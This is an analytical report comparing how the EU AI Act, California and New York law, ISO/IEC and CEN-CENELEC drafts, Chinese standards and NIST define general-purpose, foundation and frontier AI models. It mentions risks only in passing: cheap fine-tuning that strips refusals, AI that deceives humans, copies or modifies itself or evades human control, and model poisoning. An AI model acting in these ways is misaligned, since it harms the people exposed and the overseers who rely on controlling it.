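A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 floating-point operations, and the Commission expects it to estimate the total before the main training run starts. The duty to notify can therefore arise before the model is finished or built into any product. A requirement that relied on the ISO/IEC draft would be hard to apply that early, because the draft defines an AI model as one "used in an AI system".

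The provider can contest the presumption with evidence such as benchmark results. The 405 billion parameter model is a good candidate for such a challenge, because it was among the best in 2024 but is well behind the best in late 2026, and the Commission does not regard "high-impact" as a fixed level. But the provider has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case.

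The Commission will not accept safeguards as grounds for an exemption. A provider that filters out dangerous requests can count the filter towards its duty to reduce risk, but the model stays in the category. EU law classifies the model as if it had no protections and considers them afterwards. This partly answers an objection to defining a class of models by risk, which is that the danger depends on who has access and what protections are in place. Standards bodies could take the same approach.

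### Systems and modified models

The Act also defines a "general-purpose AI system" as an AI system that is based on a general-purpose AI model and can serve a variety of purposes. A general chatbot fits this definition, but the travel company's booking assistant probably doesn't, as long as its restrictions hold. The model inside the assistant is still a general-purpose AI model. EU law can therefore describe a narrow system that contains a broad model, but the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 22989 cannot.

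The two texts also differ in how they define AI systems in general. The Act's definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, refers to "explicit or implicit objectives", while ISO/IEC 22989 refers to "human-defined" ones. The EU wording more easily covers a system with objectives that nobody wrote down.

A system's breadth can also change its legal risk class. Mayer Brown reports that, under draft guidance from May 2026, a provider that presents its system as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude high-risk uses will be treated as intending those uses.

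Companies often take someone else's model and train it further. The Commission regards such a company as the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold for such a change is further training that uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

Modifying a model usually leaves its number of parameters unchanged, so that number cancels out of the compute formula, and the rule is met when the new training data exceeds a third of the original. For the 8-billion-parameter model, that means more than 5 trillion tokens. A company that trains it on a few million customer service conversations would use far fewer. The Commission expects few modifications to meet the criterion for now.

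If the company doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, this is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. With the 405 billion parameter model, the company would reach this cutoff after training on about 1.4 trillion new tokens, compared with 5.2 trillion under the ordinary rule, so it has good reason to find out how the original was trained.

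The one-third compute rule misses some dangerous changes. Training a model to stop refusing harmful requests can take a tiny fraction of the original compute. The Commission could still find that the systemic risk had changed significantly, but a developer relying on the rule would not expect that finding.

### Frontier models in American law

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to models that are designed for generality of output, can be adapted to a wide range of tasks, were trained on broad data, and took more than 10^26 operations to train (Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). It passed on 29 September 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025) and took effect on 1 January 2026.

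The threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, and the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the model is a frontier model.

California's phrase "designed for generality" is a test of the developer's aim, whereas the EU and ISO/IEC definitions depend on what the model can do. A specialised biology model would seem to fail California's test however much compute went into training. The California Legislature knew that its category was incomplete, writing in a finding in *California SB 53* (2025) that foundation models behind the frontier may also pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that the state may then need further legislation.

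New York's RAISE Act is not yet in force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She objected that the original would impose broad duties on large-scale models "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The earlier version of New York's RAISE Act also required training costs above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amended law, which Governor Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, drops the cost test and matches the scope of California's law, including the 10^26 threshold. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

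President Biden's Executive Order 14110 had already used the 10^26 figure in 2023 to decide which developers had to report to the government. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) notes that the order set a separate, lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Neither the EU nor the two states have a comparable threshold for specialised scientific models.

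### Where the categories part

The table applies each definition to the three worked cases and to three invented ones. The protein model has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens of protein sequences, which gives 6 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute. The largest language model has 1 trillion parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. All six models are already part of a product, so they clearly meet the ISO/IEC draft's definition of an AI model.

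| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Foundation model (ISO/IEC draft) | General-purpose AI model (EU) | Presumed systemic risk (EU) | Frontier model (California; New York from 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language, 1 billion parameters | 6 × 10^21 | Yes, if adaptable to many tasks | Probably not | No | No |
| Language, 8 billion parameters | 7.2 × 10^23 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Language, 405 billion parameters | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
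| Language, 1 trillion parameters | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protein, 100 billion parameters | 6 × 10^23 | Probably | Probably not | No | No |
| Weather | 10^24 | Depends on its range of uses | No, if it only models weather | No | No |

The definitions diverge most on the protein model. If biologists use it to predict the shapes of proteins, estimate the effects of mutations, and design new enzymes and antibodies, it performs many tasks in one domain, which is enough for the ISO/IEC draft. In EU law, the model meets the compute threshold but fails the output test. Nobody can use its sequences to communicate or reason in the way the Commission had in mind, although a lawyer might argue that they are text because they consist of letters. The model could still qualify by displaying significant generality, but a court would probably expect that to extend beyond proteins.

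The EU's systemic risk category covers only general-purpose AI models, so neither the presumption nor designation would apply to the protein model, even if it could help someone design a toxin. Executive Order 14110 would have covered the model because its training compute, 6 × 10^23 operations, is well above the order's threshold for biological models.

The weather model is harder to classify under the ISO/IEC draft. Its range is narrow if it only forecasts temperature and wind, but it starts to resemble a foundation model for the atmosphere if researchers can readily adapt it to predict air pollution, ocean waves and cyclone paths.

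These cases are relevant to a footnote in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the EU's general-purpose category as both "largely synonymous" with "foundation model" and "broader than" the technical term. The paper calls the category broader because a general-purpose AI model need not be at the frontier, and a frontier model might be too narrow to be general-purpose. Both points are true, but they distinguish general-purpose models from frontier models, not from foundation models.

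The claim that the two terms are nearly synonymous is reasonable for the paper's purposes. Nannini and colleagues define a foundation model as a large-scale model that its developer trained on broad data, which rules out most small and single-domain models, and they write for companies that build agents on commercial language models. The claim is much weaker under the ISO/IEC draft. Its foundation model category includes almost every general-purpose AI model as well as many models that are not general-purpose, so it is the broader category, the reverse of what the footnote suggests.

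A standard that used the ISO/IEC term to support the AI Act's duties would therefore apply to models that the law does not regulate. Its drafters would have to add the EU's conditions or use the EU's term instead.

Nannini and colleagues also treat frontier models as roughly equivalent to the Act's models with systemic risk. The 405 billion parameter model is a counterexample if "frontier" has its American legal meaning, because the EU presumes it has systemic risk but California's law doesn't apply to it. The same can be true of any model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations.

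### Measuring generality directly

All the compute thresholds stand in for something that is harder to measure, and the European Commission itself calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". The alternative is to test what a model can do. Burden and colleagues proposed a framework for this in 2025, with examples from existing models and recommendations for thresholds and metrics. As Sun and colleagues describe it, the framework judges whether a model is general-purpose by its capabilities and its generality, using four components:

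- attention and search
- comprehension and compositional expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

A model can be capable without being general, and vice versa. The speech transcriber may be excellent at turning sound into words but useless at logic. A chatbot might be mediocre at all four components but still more general. Any test of this kind therefore needs to specify how well a model must perform and in how many areas.

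This approach should work best where compute is a poor guide to a model's abilities. For example, a 1 billion parameter model distilled from a much larger one may be able to summarise, translate, write simple code and answer questions. Judged by its compute, it would probably not count as general-purpose, but a test of its abilities could show that it is. The guidelines already allow for such exceptions but don't give a method for identifying them.

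The framework would not bring EU law closer to the ISO/IEC draft. The framework's components describe broad mental abilities, which language models display much more readily than scientific models do. The protein model would probably score poorly on most of them, no matter how many biological tasks it performed.

Direct testing also costs more. The Commission wanted conditions that are "simple to check", partly to help smaller companies, though it has said it may consider benchmarks later. Before training, a developer has to plan how much compute to use but can only forecast the model's test scores. Any duty that starts before training will therefore probably need a compute threshold, even if tests of ability later replace the threshold.

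## What the European standards for the AI Act define and leave undefined

JTC 21's standards for the AI Act cover AI systems, as the Commission requested. The 2025 draft of the quality management standard has no entry for "general-purpose AI model", and the 2026 draft of the risk management standard almost certainly has none either, although both use the term in their definitions of "provider". The risk management draft also omits general-purpose AI models from two definitions it takes from the Act, without noting the change in its source lines.

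### What the Commission asked for

The Commission made its first standardisation request, M/593, in May 2023, when the Act was still a proposal. In June 2025 it replaced that request with M/613, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). The title of M/613 limits it to high-risk AI systems, and according to its recitals, the scope of the standards should stay as it was in 2023.

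The list of ten subjects predates the final law. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by level of risk, and the Council and the Parliament later added the chapter on general-purpose AI models, according to European Parliament Research. By June 2025 the Act had been in force for more than ten months, so the Commission could have added a subject for those models. It changed the deadlines and legal references but kept the list.

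Article 40 of the Act gives the presumption of conformity to high-risk AI systems "or general-purpose AI models" that follow harmonised standards, but the recital in M/613 that summarises it mentions only high-risk AI systems.

An annex to M/613 sets rules for vocabulary:

- All the standards must rely on a common set of terms.
- Terminology should build on international standards as far as possible, provided it fits the Act.
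- A standard must not contradict a definition in the Act. If it defines a term that the Act leaves undefined, the definition must not conflict with the law's intent.
- If a definition differs from the Act's without contradicting it, the foreword and Annex Z must point out the difference. Annex Z must also state that the Act's definition prevails.

JTC 21 could still add entries for models, either by copying the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model or by writing its own definition of "AI model" or "foundation model". But M/613 does not require such an entry, and the committee has little reason to add one while it is late with ten subjects.

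### No request yet for general-purpose models

Article 40 requires the Commission to request standards for the high-risk requirements. It also allows for requests on the obligations of general-purpose AI model providers, but only "as applicable", which leaves the timing to the Commission. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have made a request on those obligations. CEN-CENELEC lists only requests M/593 and M/613 as the basis for JTC 21's work on the Act.

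The Commission has relied on the code of practice first. This is consistent with Article 53 of the Act, under which providers can use a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published.

In July 2026, the European Union amended Article 40 of the Act to require the Commission to request further standards "without undue delay". These standards are meant to help companies comply with the high-risk rules and EU product laws, such as those on medical devices, at the same time. The new requirement doesn't cover general-purpose AI models.

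The Commission will probably have to write another request soon. JTC 21 missed M/613's deadline of 31 August 2025, and the request expires on 28 February 2027. Any of the ten subjects still unfinished by then will need an extension or a new request, as happened in 2025. That would be a convenient time to add general-purpose AI models, though the Commission isn't legally required to.

### When the high-risk rules apply

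The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The July amendment delayed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they don't change.

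The hiring-tool provider that follows EN 18286 is therefore presumed to conform with duties that won't apply for about another year, but the obligations for general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025.

### The quality management draft

The fullest public text of the quality management standard is the enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025). Its terms clause has 55 entries in four groups:

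| Group | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management systems | 30 | audit, competence, quality policy |
| The AI Act | 9 | AI system, deployer, provider |
| AI systems | 8 | inference, machine learning model, training |
| Risk management | 8 | harm, hazard, severity |

The standard defines "AI system" (3.2.1) as the Act does, except that it uses "can" instead of "may". It takes five other entries from ISO/IEC 22989, but not that standard's definitions of "AI system" or "model". Because it copies the five entries individually and cites the 2022 edition, SC 42's planned entry for "foundation model" would not be added automatically.

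One of the five is "machine learning model" (3.3.3), a "mathematical construct that generates an inference or prediction" from input data. The example is the line y = 3 + 7x, which a computer can fit to a handful of points. By this definition, both that equation and the largest language model on the market are machine learning models.

The broad definition of "machine learning model" has little effect because the requirements barely use the term. Outside the terms clause, it appears only in an example about systems that keep learning after release. "AI model", which that clause doesn't define, appears in a non-binding recommendation that providers link each version of an AI system to its components, "such as software or specific AI models". With such a record, an auditor could see which language model a hiring tool used on a given date.

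"General-purpose AI model" appears only in the entry for "provider" (3.2.5). As in the Act, a provider is a body that develops or commissions an AI system or a general-purpose AI model and then, under its own name, brings it to market or, if it is a system, puts it into service. A company that releases only a general-purpose AI model is therefore a provider, and nearly all of the draft's requirements are addressed to "the provider".

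That company would still have almost nothing to do, because the requirements concern AI systems and it has none. For example, the provider must identify the legal requirements that "these AI systems must comply with", determine which AI systems its quality management system covers, and keep technical documentation "for each AI system".

Adding a definition of "general-purpose AI model" would clarify which companies count as providers, but the duties would still apply only to their AI systems. To cover models, the drafters would have to change the requirements themselves, for instance by asking for technical documentation "for each AI system and each general-purpose AI model".

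Some of the draft's other definitions are already wide enough to apply to models. "Regulatory requirement" (3.1.24) covers whatever an organisation must do to comply with applicable law, including at least the whole AI Act. The entry for "object of conformity assessment" (3.1.30) lists products, data and designs among its examples. A committee could therefore write requirements for models without changing either definition.

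The draft's Annex ZA has the same limit. It maps the standard's clauses to Article 17 of the Act, on quality management, and to provisions on technical documentation and monitoring after release, but it has no row for the obligations of general-purpose AI model providers. A model developer that followed every clause would still gain no presumption of conformity with those obligations.

### The published standard

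Digital Policy Alert reports that EN 18286:2026 was adopted on 12 July 2026 and that Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 cited it in the Official Journal. The iTeh Standards catalogue records a formal vote, so JTC 21 had an opportunity to revise the enquiry draft before publication and doesn't seem to have used the 2025 option to skip that vote.

The draft's scope covered "organizations that provide AI systems", without further limits. The final version adds that the standard is "primarily intended" for organisations that place high-risk AI systems on the market or put them into service, and that it isn't specific to any sector. The word "primarily" leaves other companies free to use it. A chatbot company with no high-risk product could adopt the standard as good practice, but it would have no use for the presumption of conformity because the Act's quality management duty wouldn't apply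 to it.

With the added sentence, the standard has even less to do with general-purpose AI models. CEN-CENELEC likewise presents EN 18286 as a way to comply with Article 17, which applies only to providers of high-risk AI systems.

The published entry for "provider" probably still mentions general-purpose AI models. M/613 forbids a standard to contradict the Act's definition, and dropping the mention would remove half of that definition, which comes close to contradicting it. Exact wording for a contract or an audit is safer to take from EN 18286:2026 itself, because the draft had errors that a careful editor would have fixed. For example, the draft's Annex ZA pairs the number M/613 with the reference of the 2023 decision, which M/613 had repealed four months earlier.

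### The risk management draft

The terms clause of prEN 18228, the CEN-CENELEC draft on risk management, begins with a group called "Terms relating to the AI Act". The group's 13 entries are all adapted from Article 3 of the Act. They do not include "general-purpose AI model", although it would belong in this group.

Cross-references suggest that "general-purpose AI model" isn't defined elsewhere in the draft either. When a definition uses a term that has its own entry, the entry's number follows the term. In the definition of "provider" (3.1.5), "AI system" is followed by its number each time, but "general-purpose AI model" appears twice without one. The entry also spells the term in two ways, once without the hyphen.

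Article 3 of the Act contains a run of six definitions that bear on this subject, from point 63 to point 68:

- general-purpose AI model
- high-impact capabilities
- systemic risk
- general-purpose AI system
- floating-point operation
- downstream provider

prEN 18228 includes none of these terms in the AI Act group, and neither does the quality management standard. Most of the omissions make sense in standards about high-risk systems, but the omission of "downstream provider" is harder to explain. The term means a provider of an AI system that integrates an AI model, whether the provider made the model itself or obtained it from another company. This definition covers the hiring-tool company and many other companies that will use these standards.

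The term "downstream provider" would help drafters write requirements for companies that use another organization's model in their AI systems. For example, drafters could ask a downstream provider to record what the developer had disclosed about the model's weaknesses. Without the term, they can still write "a provider whose AI system contains a model supplied by another organization", which is longer but just as clear.

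Both drafts define the "performance" of an AI system as its ability to achieve its intended purpose. The travel assistant's performance is therefore how well it finds flights, and does not include its hidden ability to break into networks. Neither the AI Act group in prEN 18228 nor the terms clause of the 2025 quality management draft has a term for what a system or model can do beyond its purpose. A requirement to test "performance" would not cover such abilities unless another clause included them.

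prEN 18228 is also limited to systems. It is for organisations "providing AI systems" and covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights associated with an AI system. As with EN 18286, a company that only releases models may count as a provider but has no system to apply the process to.

### Two definitions that lost a phrase

Article 3(9) of the Act defines "placing on the market" as the first making available of "an AI system or a general-purpose AI model" on the EU market. Article 3(10) defines "making available on the market" as the supply of either one for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. The July 2026 amendment changed other parts of Article 3 but not these definitions.

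The corresponding entries in prEN 18228 mention only AI systems:

| Term | What the Act covers | What prEN 18228 covers | Changes listed in the source line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing on the market (3.1.8) | AI systems and general-purpose AI models | AI systems | Removed "means the", added notes |
| Making available on the market (3.1.9) | AI systems and general-purpose AI models | AI systems | Removed "means the" |

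The source lines list the removal of two unimportant words but not the removal of an entire class of models. A reader who relied on them would think that the definitions meant the same as the Act's.

The same words are missing from two consecutive entries, so the drafters probably cut them deliberately, to suit a standard about AI systems, and then forgot to record the change. Other source lines in the two drafts are also incomplete. In the definition of "serious incident", both drafts replace the Act's reference to "Union law" with "applicable regulatory requirements", and neither source line records the change. In its definition of "intended purpose", the quality management draft also replaces "provider" with "organization", but its source line records only the removal of "a".

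Plainer mistakes include the entry for "intended purpose" in prEN 18228, which gives the number for "AI system" as 3.3.1, the number of the entry for "testing". These mistakes suggest hurried editing, and there is no sign that anyone was trying to exclude models quietly.

A standard can put a label in angle brackets before a definition to show that it applies only in a certain field. prEN 18228 does this for "performance", which it labels "<AI system>". The same label on the two market definitions would have shown readers that they are narrower than the Act's.

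### What follows from the missing phrase

The shortened definitions conflict with the definition of "provider" a few lines earlier. Under that entry, a provider can be a body that develops a general-purpose AI model and "places it on the market". If placing on the market means the first making available of an AI system, nobody can place a model on the market, and the words about models in "provider" apply to nothing.

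In the draft, "places it on the market" has no entry number after it, so the phrase might keep its ordinary meaning or the Act's. That reading is reasonable, but a reader shouldn't have to rely on a missing number to work out who a provider is.

Three companies show how much depends on this:

| Company | Provider under the Act? | Provider under prEN 18228, read literally? | Does it have an AI system to which the draft's process applies? |
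|---|---|---|---|
| Releases a general-purpose AI model as a file and sells nothing else | Yes | No | No |
| Sells a hiring tool built on that model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sells a chatbot built on its own model | Yes, of the model and the chatbot | Yes, of the chatbot | Yes, the chatbot |

The first company's classification changes, but it has the same duties under the standard. For the other two, the risk management process applies to the same products under either wording.

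Restoring the lost phrase wouldn't change the timing either. The draft divides a system's life into "pre-market" and "post-market" stages, and both definitions refer to "the AI system". Suppose a developer releases a model in March and the hiring-tool company launches its product in September. Under the Act, these are two separate placings on the market. Under the draft, the hiring tool is in its pre-market stage until September, with or without the phrase.

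The Act's definition prevails in law, so a model developer could not avoid its obligations by pointing to prEN 18228 and arguing that it had never placed anything on the market. M/613 requires the standard's foreword and Annex Z to disclose differences from the Act's definitions, but the foreword of the May 2026 draft mentions none, which is a compliance problem for the committee. The Commission could raise this when it assesses the finished standard for citation.

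The more serious risk is that another committee will copy the entries. M/613 requires a common set of terms, and the quality management draft already takes its definitions of "risk", "harm" and "fundamental rights" from prEN 18228. If the Commission eventually requests standards for general-purpose AI models, a drafter might also take "placing on the market" from the risk management standard, trusting a source line that shows only minor changes.

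A later standard might then require developers to report serious incidents that occur "after placing on the market". Under the shortened definition, releasing a model would not start that duty, so a developer could argue that it did not have to report incidents until it also launched a chatbot. The drafters could avoid this by checking the entry against the Act.

JTC 21 could easily fix both entries by restoring "or a general-purpose AI model", which would not change any requirement for AI systems, or by keeping the short versions and adding the label and an accurate source line. National bodies could ask for either fix in their enquiry comments. But if the committee skips the formal vote on prEN 18228, CEN and CENELEC could still publish the incomplete definitions as they are.

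Until then, anyone who borrows a definition from these standards should compare it with the Act word by word and check its entry number. The quality management draft cites "risk" as entry 3.19 of prEN 18228, but it is entry 3.6.5 in the May 2026 version.

### The companion standards

The 2025 quality management draft lists the other main standards and the articles that they support. Apart from prEN 18228, they are:

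| Standard | Subject | Article of the Act |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | 10 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12 to 14 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 |

All these articles set requirements for high-risk AI systems, so the standards don't obviously need a category for general-purpose AI models. The supporting standards are also about systems. Even prEN ISO/IEC 23282, the one closest to language models, is about evaluating "natural language processing systems".

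M/613 defines "accuracy" as the capability of an AI system to perform the task for which it was designed, and JTC 21 has to use that meaning in prEN 18229-2. The standard can therefore set out how to measure whether a hiring tool ranks applicants correctly, but "accuracy" will not cover what else the underlying model can do.

The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is the most likely to need terms for models. Article 15 requires protection against "model poisoning", in which an attacker tampers with a pre-trained component, and against inputs designed to make an AI model fail. Under M/613, the standard is meant to cover everything in that part of the article, and its drafters can hardly do this without discussing the model separately from the system.

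That would still not require distinguishing general-purpose models from other models. An attacker can poison a small image classifier or a very large language model, and either attack may cause the hiring tool or medical device that uses the model to fail. The drafters instead need a workable definition of "AI model" as a component. SC 42's draft definition, a model "used in an AI system", would suit this purpose well because the requirement applies only to models inside high-risk systems.

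The dataset standard may also need the term "AI model". Article 10, as amended in July 2026, applies to high-risk systems that use techniques "involving the training of AI models with data". Neither the Act nor the 2025 quality management draft defines the term, so each working group will have to decide what it means unless JTC 21 supplies a definition.

### Where the law already sorts systems by their models

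The distinction matters in one part of the high-risk rules, even though the standards don't define it. Some high-risk systems need a check by a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a national authority. In July 2026 the EU added a list of codes to the Act, in Annex XIV, to show which kinds of AI each notified body is competent to assess.

One code, AIH 0301, covers "generative AI systems, including AI systems based on general-purpose AI models". Other machine learning has separate codes for systems that process text, images, sound or structured data. A company that builds a medical device on a large language model and needs a notified body would look for one with both the code for medical devices and AIH 0301, since competence with older text classifiers would not be enough.

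To apply the code, a notified body has to decide whether the model inside a system is a general-purpose AI model. The Act's definition and the Commission's guidelines will help, but the wording of Annex XIV is inconsistent. The heading above the code lists general-purpose AI models and generative AI as alternatives, while the code classes systems based on general-purpose AI models as a kind of generative AI system. A device that uses a general-purpose AI model only to sort scans into categories would clearly fit the heading but might not fit the code.

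JTC 21 could settle such cases in its standard on conformity assessment, one of the ten subjects in M/613. Of the standards the Commission has requested so far, this one has the strongest practical reason to include an entry for "general-purpose AI model", because assessors will need to recognise such a model to know whether they are qualified to examine the system.

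## How other standards bodies define large and foundation models

China's national standards define "large model", and one of them sets out tests that depend on the term. Neither the published ISO/IEC vocabulary nor the European drafts have an equivalent. The Chinese definition is broad enough to cover almost any modern language model. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has used a much narrower term, "dual-use foundation model", which covers only models with dangerous abilities.

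These bodies can be compared by whether they have an entry for a broadly capable model, whether that entry sets a threshold of scale or capability, and whether any requirement depends on it.

### China's AI vocabulary

China's GB/T standards are recommended national standards, which are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. The national AI vocabulary is GB/T 41867, from October 2022. Its definition of "AI system" is close to the one in ISO/IEC 22989, published three months earlier.

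GB/T 41867 doesn't seem to have an entry for a large or foundation model. Chinese standards from 2025 use its entries for "AI system", "classification model" and "reinforcement learning", but for broadly capable models they use a term from another standard or define their own.

### The "large model" entry

GB/T 45288.1, the first part of a series on large models, dates from February 2025. The Internet Society of China's *General Technical and Application Support Capability Requirements for Government Large Models* (2025) reproduces its entry for "large-scale model". The entry defines the term as a deep learning model trained on a large amount of data, with a complex computing architecture, that can handle complex tasks and generalises to some degree. According to a note, the number of parameters depends on the model's function and type of data, but is generally at least 100 million.

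This threshold is low. The largest version of BERT, from 2018, had more than three times as many parameters. The 1 billion parameter language model from the earlier examples has ten times as many, although EU law probably doesn't treat it as general-purpose. A smaller model could also qualify, because the figure is in a note and comes with the word "generally".

The Chinese definition of a large model also doesn't require a wide range of tasks. In machine learning, a model generalises if it performs well on data it hasn't seen before, which a good single-purpose model can do. The speech transcriber that the European Commission excludes from its general-purpose category would therefore probably count as a large model under the Chinese definition. The Chinese term is mainly about size and complexity, whereas the ISO/IEC draft's "foundation model" is about breadth.

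The same note states that, once training has converged, the logarithm of a model's parameter count is proportional to the logarithm of the amount of training data. In symbols, for some constant *k*:

log(parameters) = *k* × log(training data)

The note's rule is unsuitable for working out how large a model is. The 8 billion parameter model in the earlier examples was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which gives *k* ≈ 0.75. With the same *k*, a 405 billion parameter model would need about 2,800 trillion tokens, but the real one was trained on 15.6 trillion. The note could still be correct if training had not converged for one or both models, but the rule would then be of little use for classifying the models that companies release.

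### The tests in Part 2

*Artificial intelligence—Large-scale model—Part 2* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025) sets out how to evaluate large models. It takes its terms from GB/T 45288.1 and cites that standard without a year, so a new definition there would also apply to the tests. It lists the national AI vocabulary, GB/T 41867, only in its bibliography and so doesn't adopt it.

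Part 2 describes 46 tasks, 30 for understanding content and 16 for generating it. It assigns them to seven types of model according to the data they handle. A text model has 12 basic tasks, including translation, summarising and causal reasoning, and five advanced ones, including mathematics and writing code. Assessors need at least 200 test items for each ability and average the results of three runs.

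These tests measure breadth much more directly than the definition does. A model with 300 million parameters that only sorts customer reviews might be a large model, but it would do badly on most of the basic text tasks. Part 2 could therefore help a drafter who wants to require a certain range of abilities. But it gives no pass mark that the drafter could use as a cutoff, even though a model must pass the basic tests before it takes the advanced ones.

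None of the 46 tasks measures whether a model could help someone attack a computer network or make a weapon. Human raters score harmfulness from one to five, but the top score goes to a model that refuses all harmful requests. A model that can write attack code but always refuses would get the same score as one that can't write it. By contrast, the European Commission disregards safeguards when it decides whether a model has systemic risk.

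### A definition that TC260 dropped

In its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (February 2024), TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, defined a foundation model as a deep neural network that developers train on large amounts of data "for general goals" and can adapt to multiple kinds of downstream tasks. The definition has no threshold, but a company that built its service on someone else's foundation model had to choose one on file with the authorities.

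For example, a company that wanted to build a homework helper on another developer's model first had to decide whether that model was a foundation model. If it was, and the developer hadn't filed it, using it would have violated the requirement.

The document became a national standard, GB/T 45654, which the authorities issued on 25 April 2025 and put into effect on 1 November. Its official English title is *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025). Translators often write "safety" where this title has "security", as the Chinese word *anquan* covers both.

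The English translation of the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) has seven entries in its terms clause, and "foundation model" is no longer one of them. The model safety clause no longer includes the rule about third-party models. But the transparency clause still recommends that providers disclose "information on foundation model usage". The missing definition probably causes little trouble there, because a provider can satisfy the recommendation by naming the model it uses.

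The requirements of GB/T 45654 also omit a passage that is more relevant to capable models. In that passage, the 2024 document told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks and to be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. It also mentioned malware and biological and chemical weapons. These risks depend on a model's capabilities, but TC260 addressed the passage to every provider of generative AI services and didn't connect it to the term "foundation model". The preface and introduction of GB/T 45654 don't explain the omission.

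The rest is mostly about content. An appendix lists 31 risks, such as incitement, discrimination, infringement of intellectual property and unreliable answers, and at least 90% of a model's sampled outputs must be free of them. This rule is the same for all models, regardless of size or capability.

According to its introduction, GB/T 45654 is mainly for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. This criterion is based on influence on society, so a popular chatbot with a weak model could be in that group, but a highly capable model that a company uses only for its own research would not be.

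This focus on the service also fits a Chinese criminal case that Sun and colleagues describe. A court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. It held them responsible, rather than the underlying model, because it found that components of the application had led the model to produce the material.

### Two industry standards, two definitions

The Internet Society of China, an industry association, publishes "group standards", which rank below national ones. On 18 July 2025 it published two that use different terms for broadly capable models.

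The standard on government models adopts the "large model" entry from GB/T 45288.1 and adds a narrower term, "government large model", for a model designed specifically for government work. The narrower term depends on what the model was designed for, so an unmodified language model used by both a ministry and a bank is a large model but arguably not a government large model, even at the ministry. The standard also requires support for models filed under China's rules for generative AI services, so it retains the idea of choosing among filed models, which was removed from GB/T 45654.

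The Internet Society of China's *Guidelines for compliance management for general-purpose foundational model of artificial intelligence* (2025) defines its own term, "general-purpose foundational model", as an AI model that is trained on a large-scale dataset and can adapt to a broad range of downstream tasks. The entry has no source line and no threshold. The Chinese term literally means "general-purpose large model", so a reader who compares only the English names would miss the link to GB/T 45288, which the document lists in its bibliography.

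The choice of standard matters for the speech transcriber, which is probably a large model under the first standard but isn't a general-purpose foundational model under the second if transcription is all it can do.

The second term matters much more, because the standard's annex of 49 compliance obligations applies to organisations that develop general-purpose foundational models or offer services based on them. These obligations range from security assessments to labelling AI-generated content. The standard also requires security measures suited to the scale and type of the parameters an organisation handles. Of the Chinese requirements described here, this one comes closest to requiring more protection as models grow, but it gives no figures, so two auditors could reasonably disagree about how much protection is enough.

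### NIST's "dual-use foundation model"

NIST's main guidance on AI risk, the AI Risk Management Framework, is voluntary and applies to AI systems in general. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) quotes its recommendation that development and deployment should cease safely if a system presents unacceptable risks, including catastrophic ones. This recommendation can be applied without defining a special class of models, but it doesn't help developers decide which models to examine most closely.

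In July 2024, NIST added a profile for generative AI. In the profile, "generative AI" generally means generative foundation models, according to a footnote. The profile sets no minimum scale for these models, but its list of risks includes easier access to information about chemical and biological weapons.

NIST's narrower term came from President Biden's since-revoked Executive Order 14110. A dual-use foundation model:

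- is trained on broad data
- generally uses self-supervision
- has at least tens of billions of parameters
- is applicable across a wide range of contexts
- performs very well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety

The order's examples of such tasks included helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards. "Dual-use foundation model" is the only term in this comparison that requires both breadth and dangerous ability.

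The parameter condition is the definition's weak point. It excludes the 8 billion parameter model, and it also excludes a small model distilled from a much larger one, however good that model is at finding ways into computer networks. The 405 billion parameter model meets the first four conditions, but someone would have to test it for the fifth. The protein model has enough parameters but would probably fail the conditions on broad data and range of contexts.

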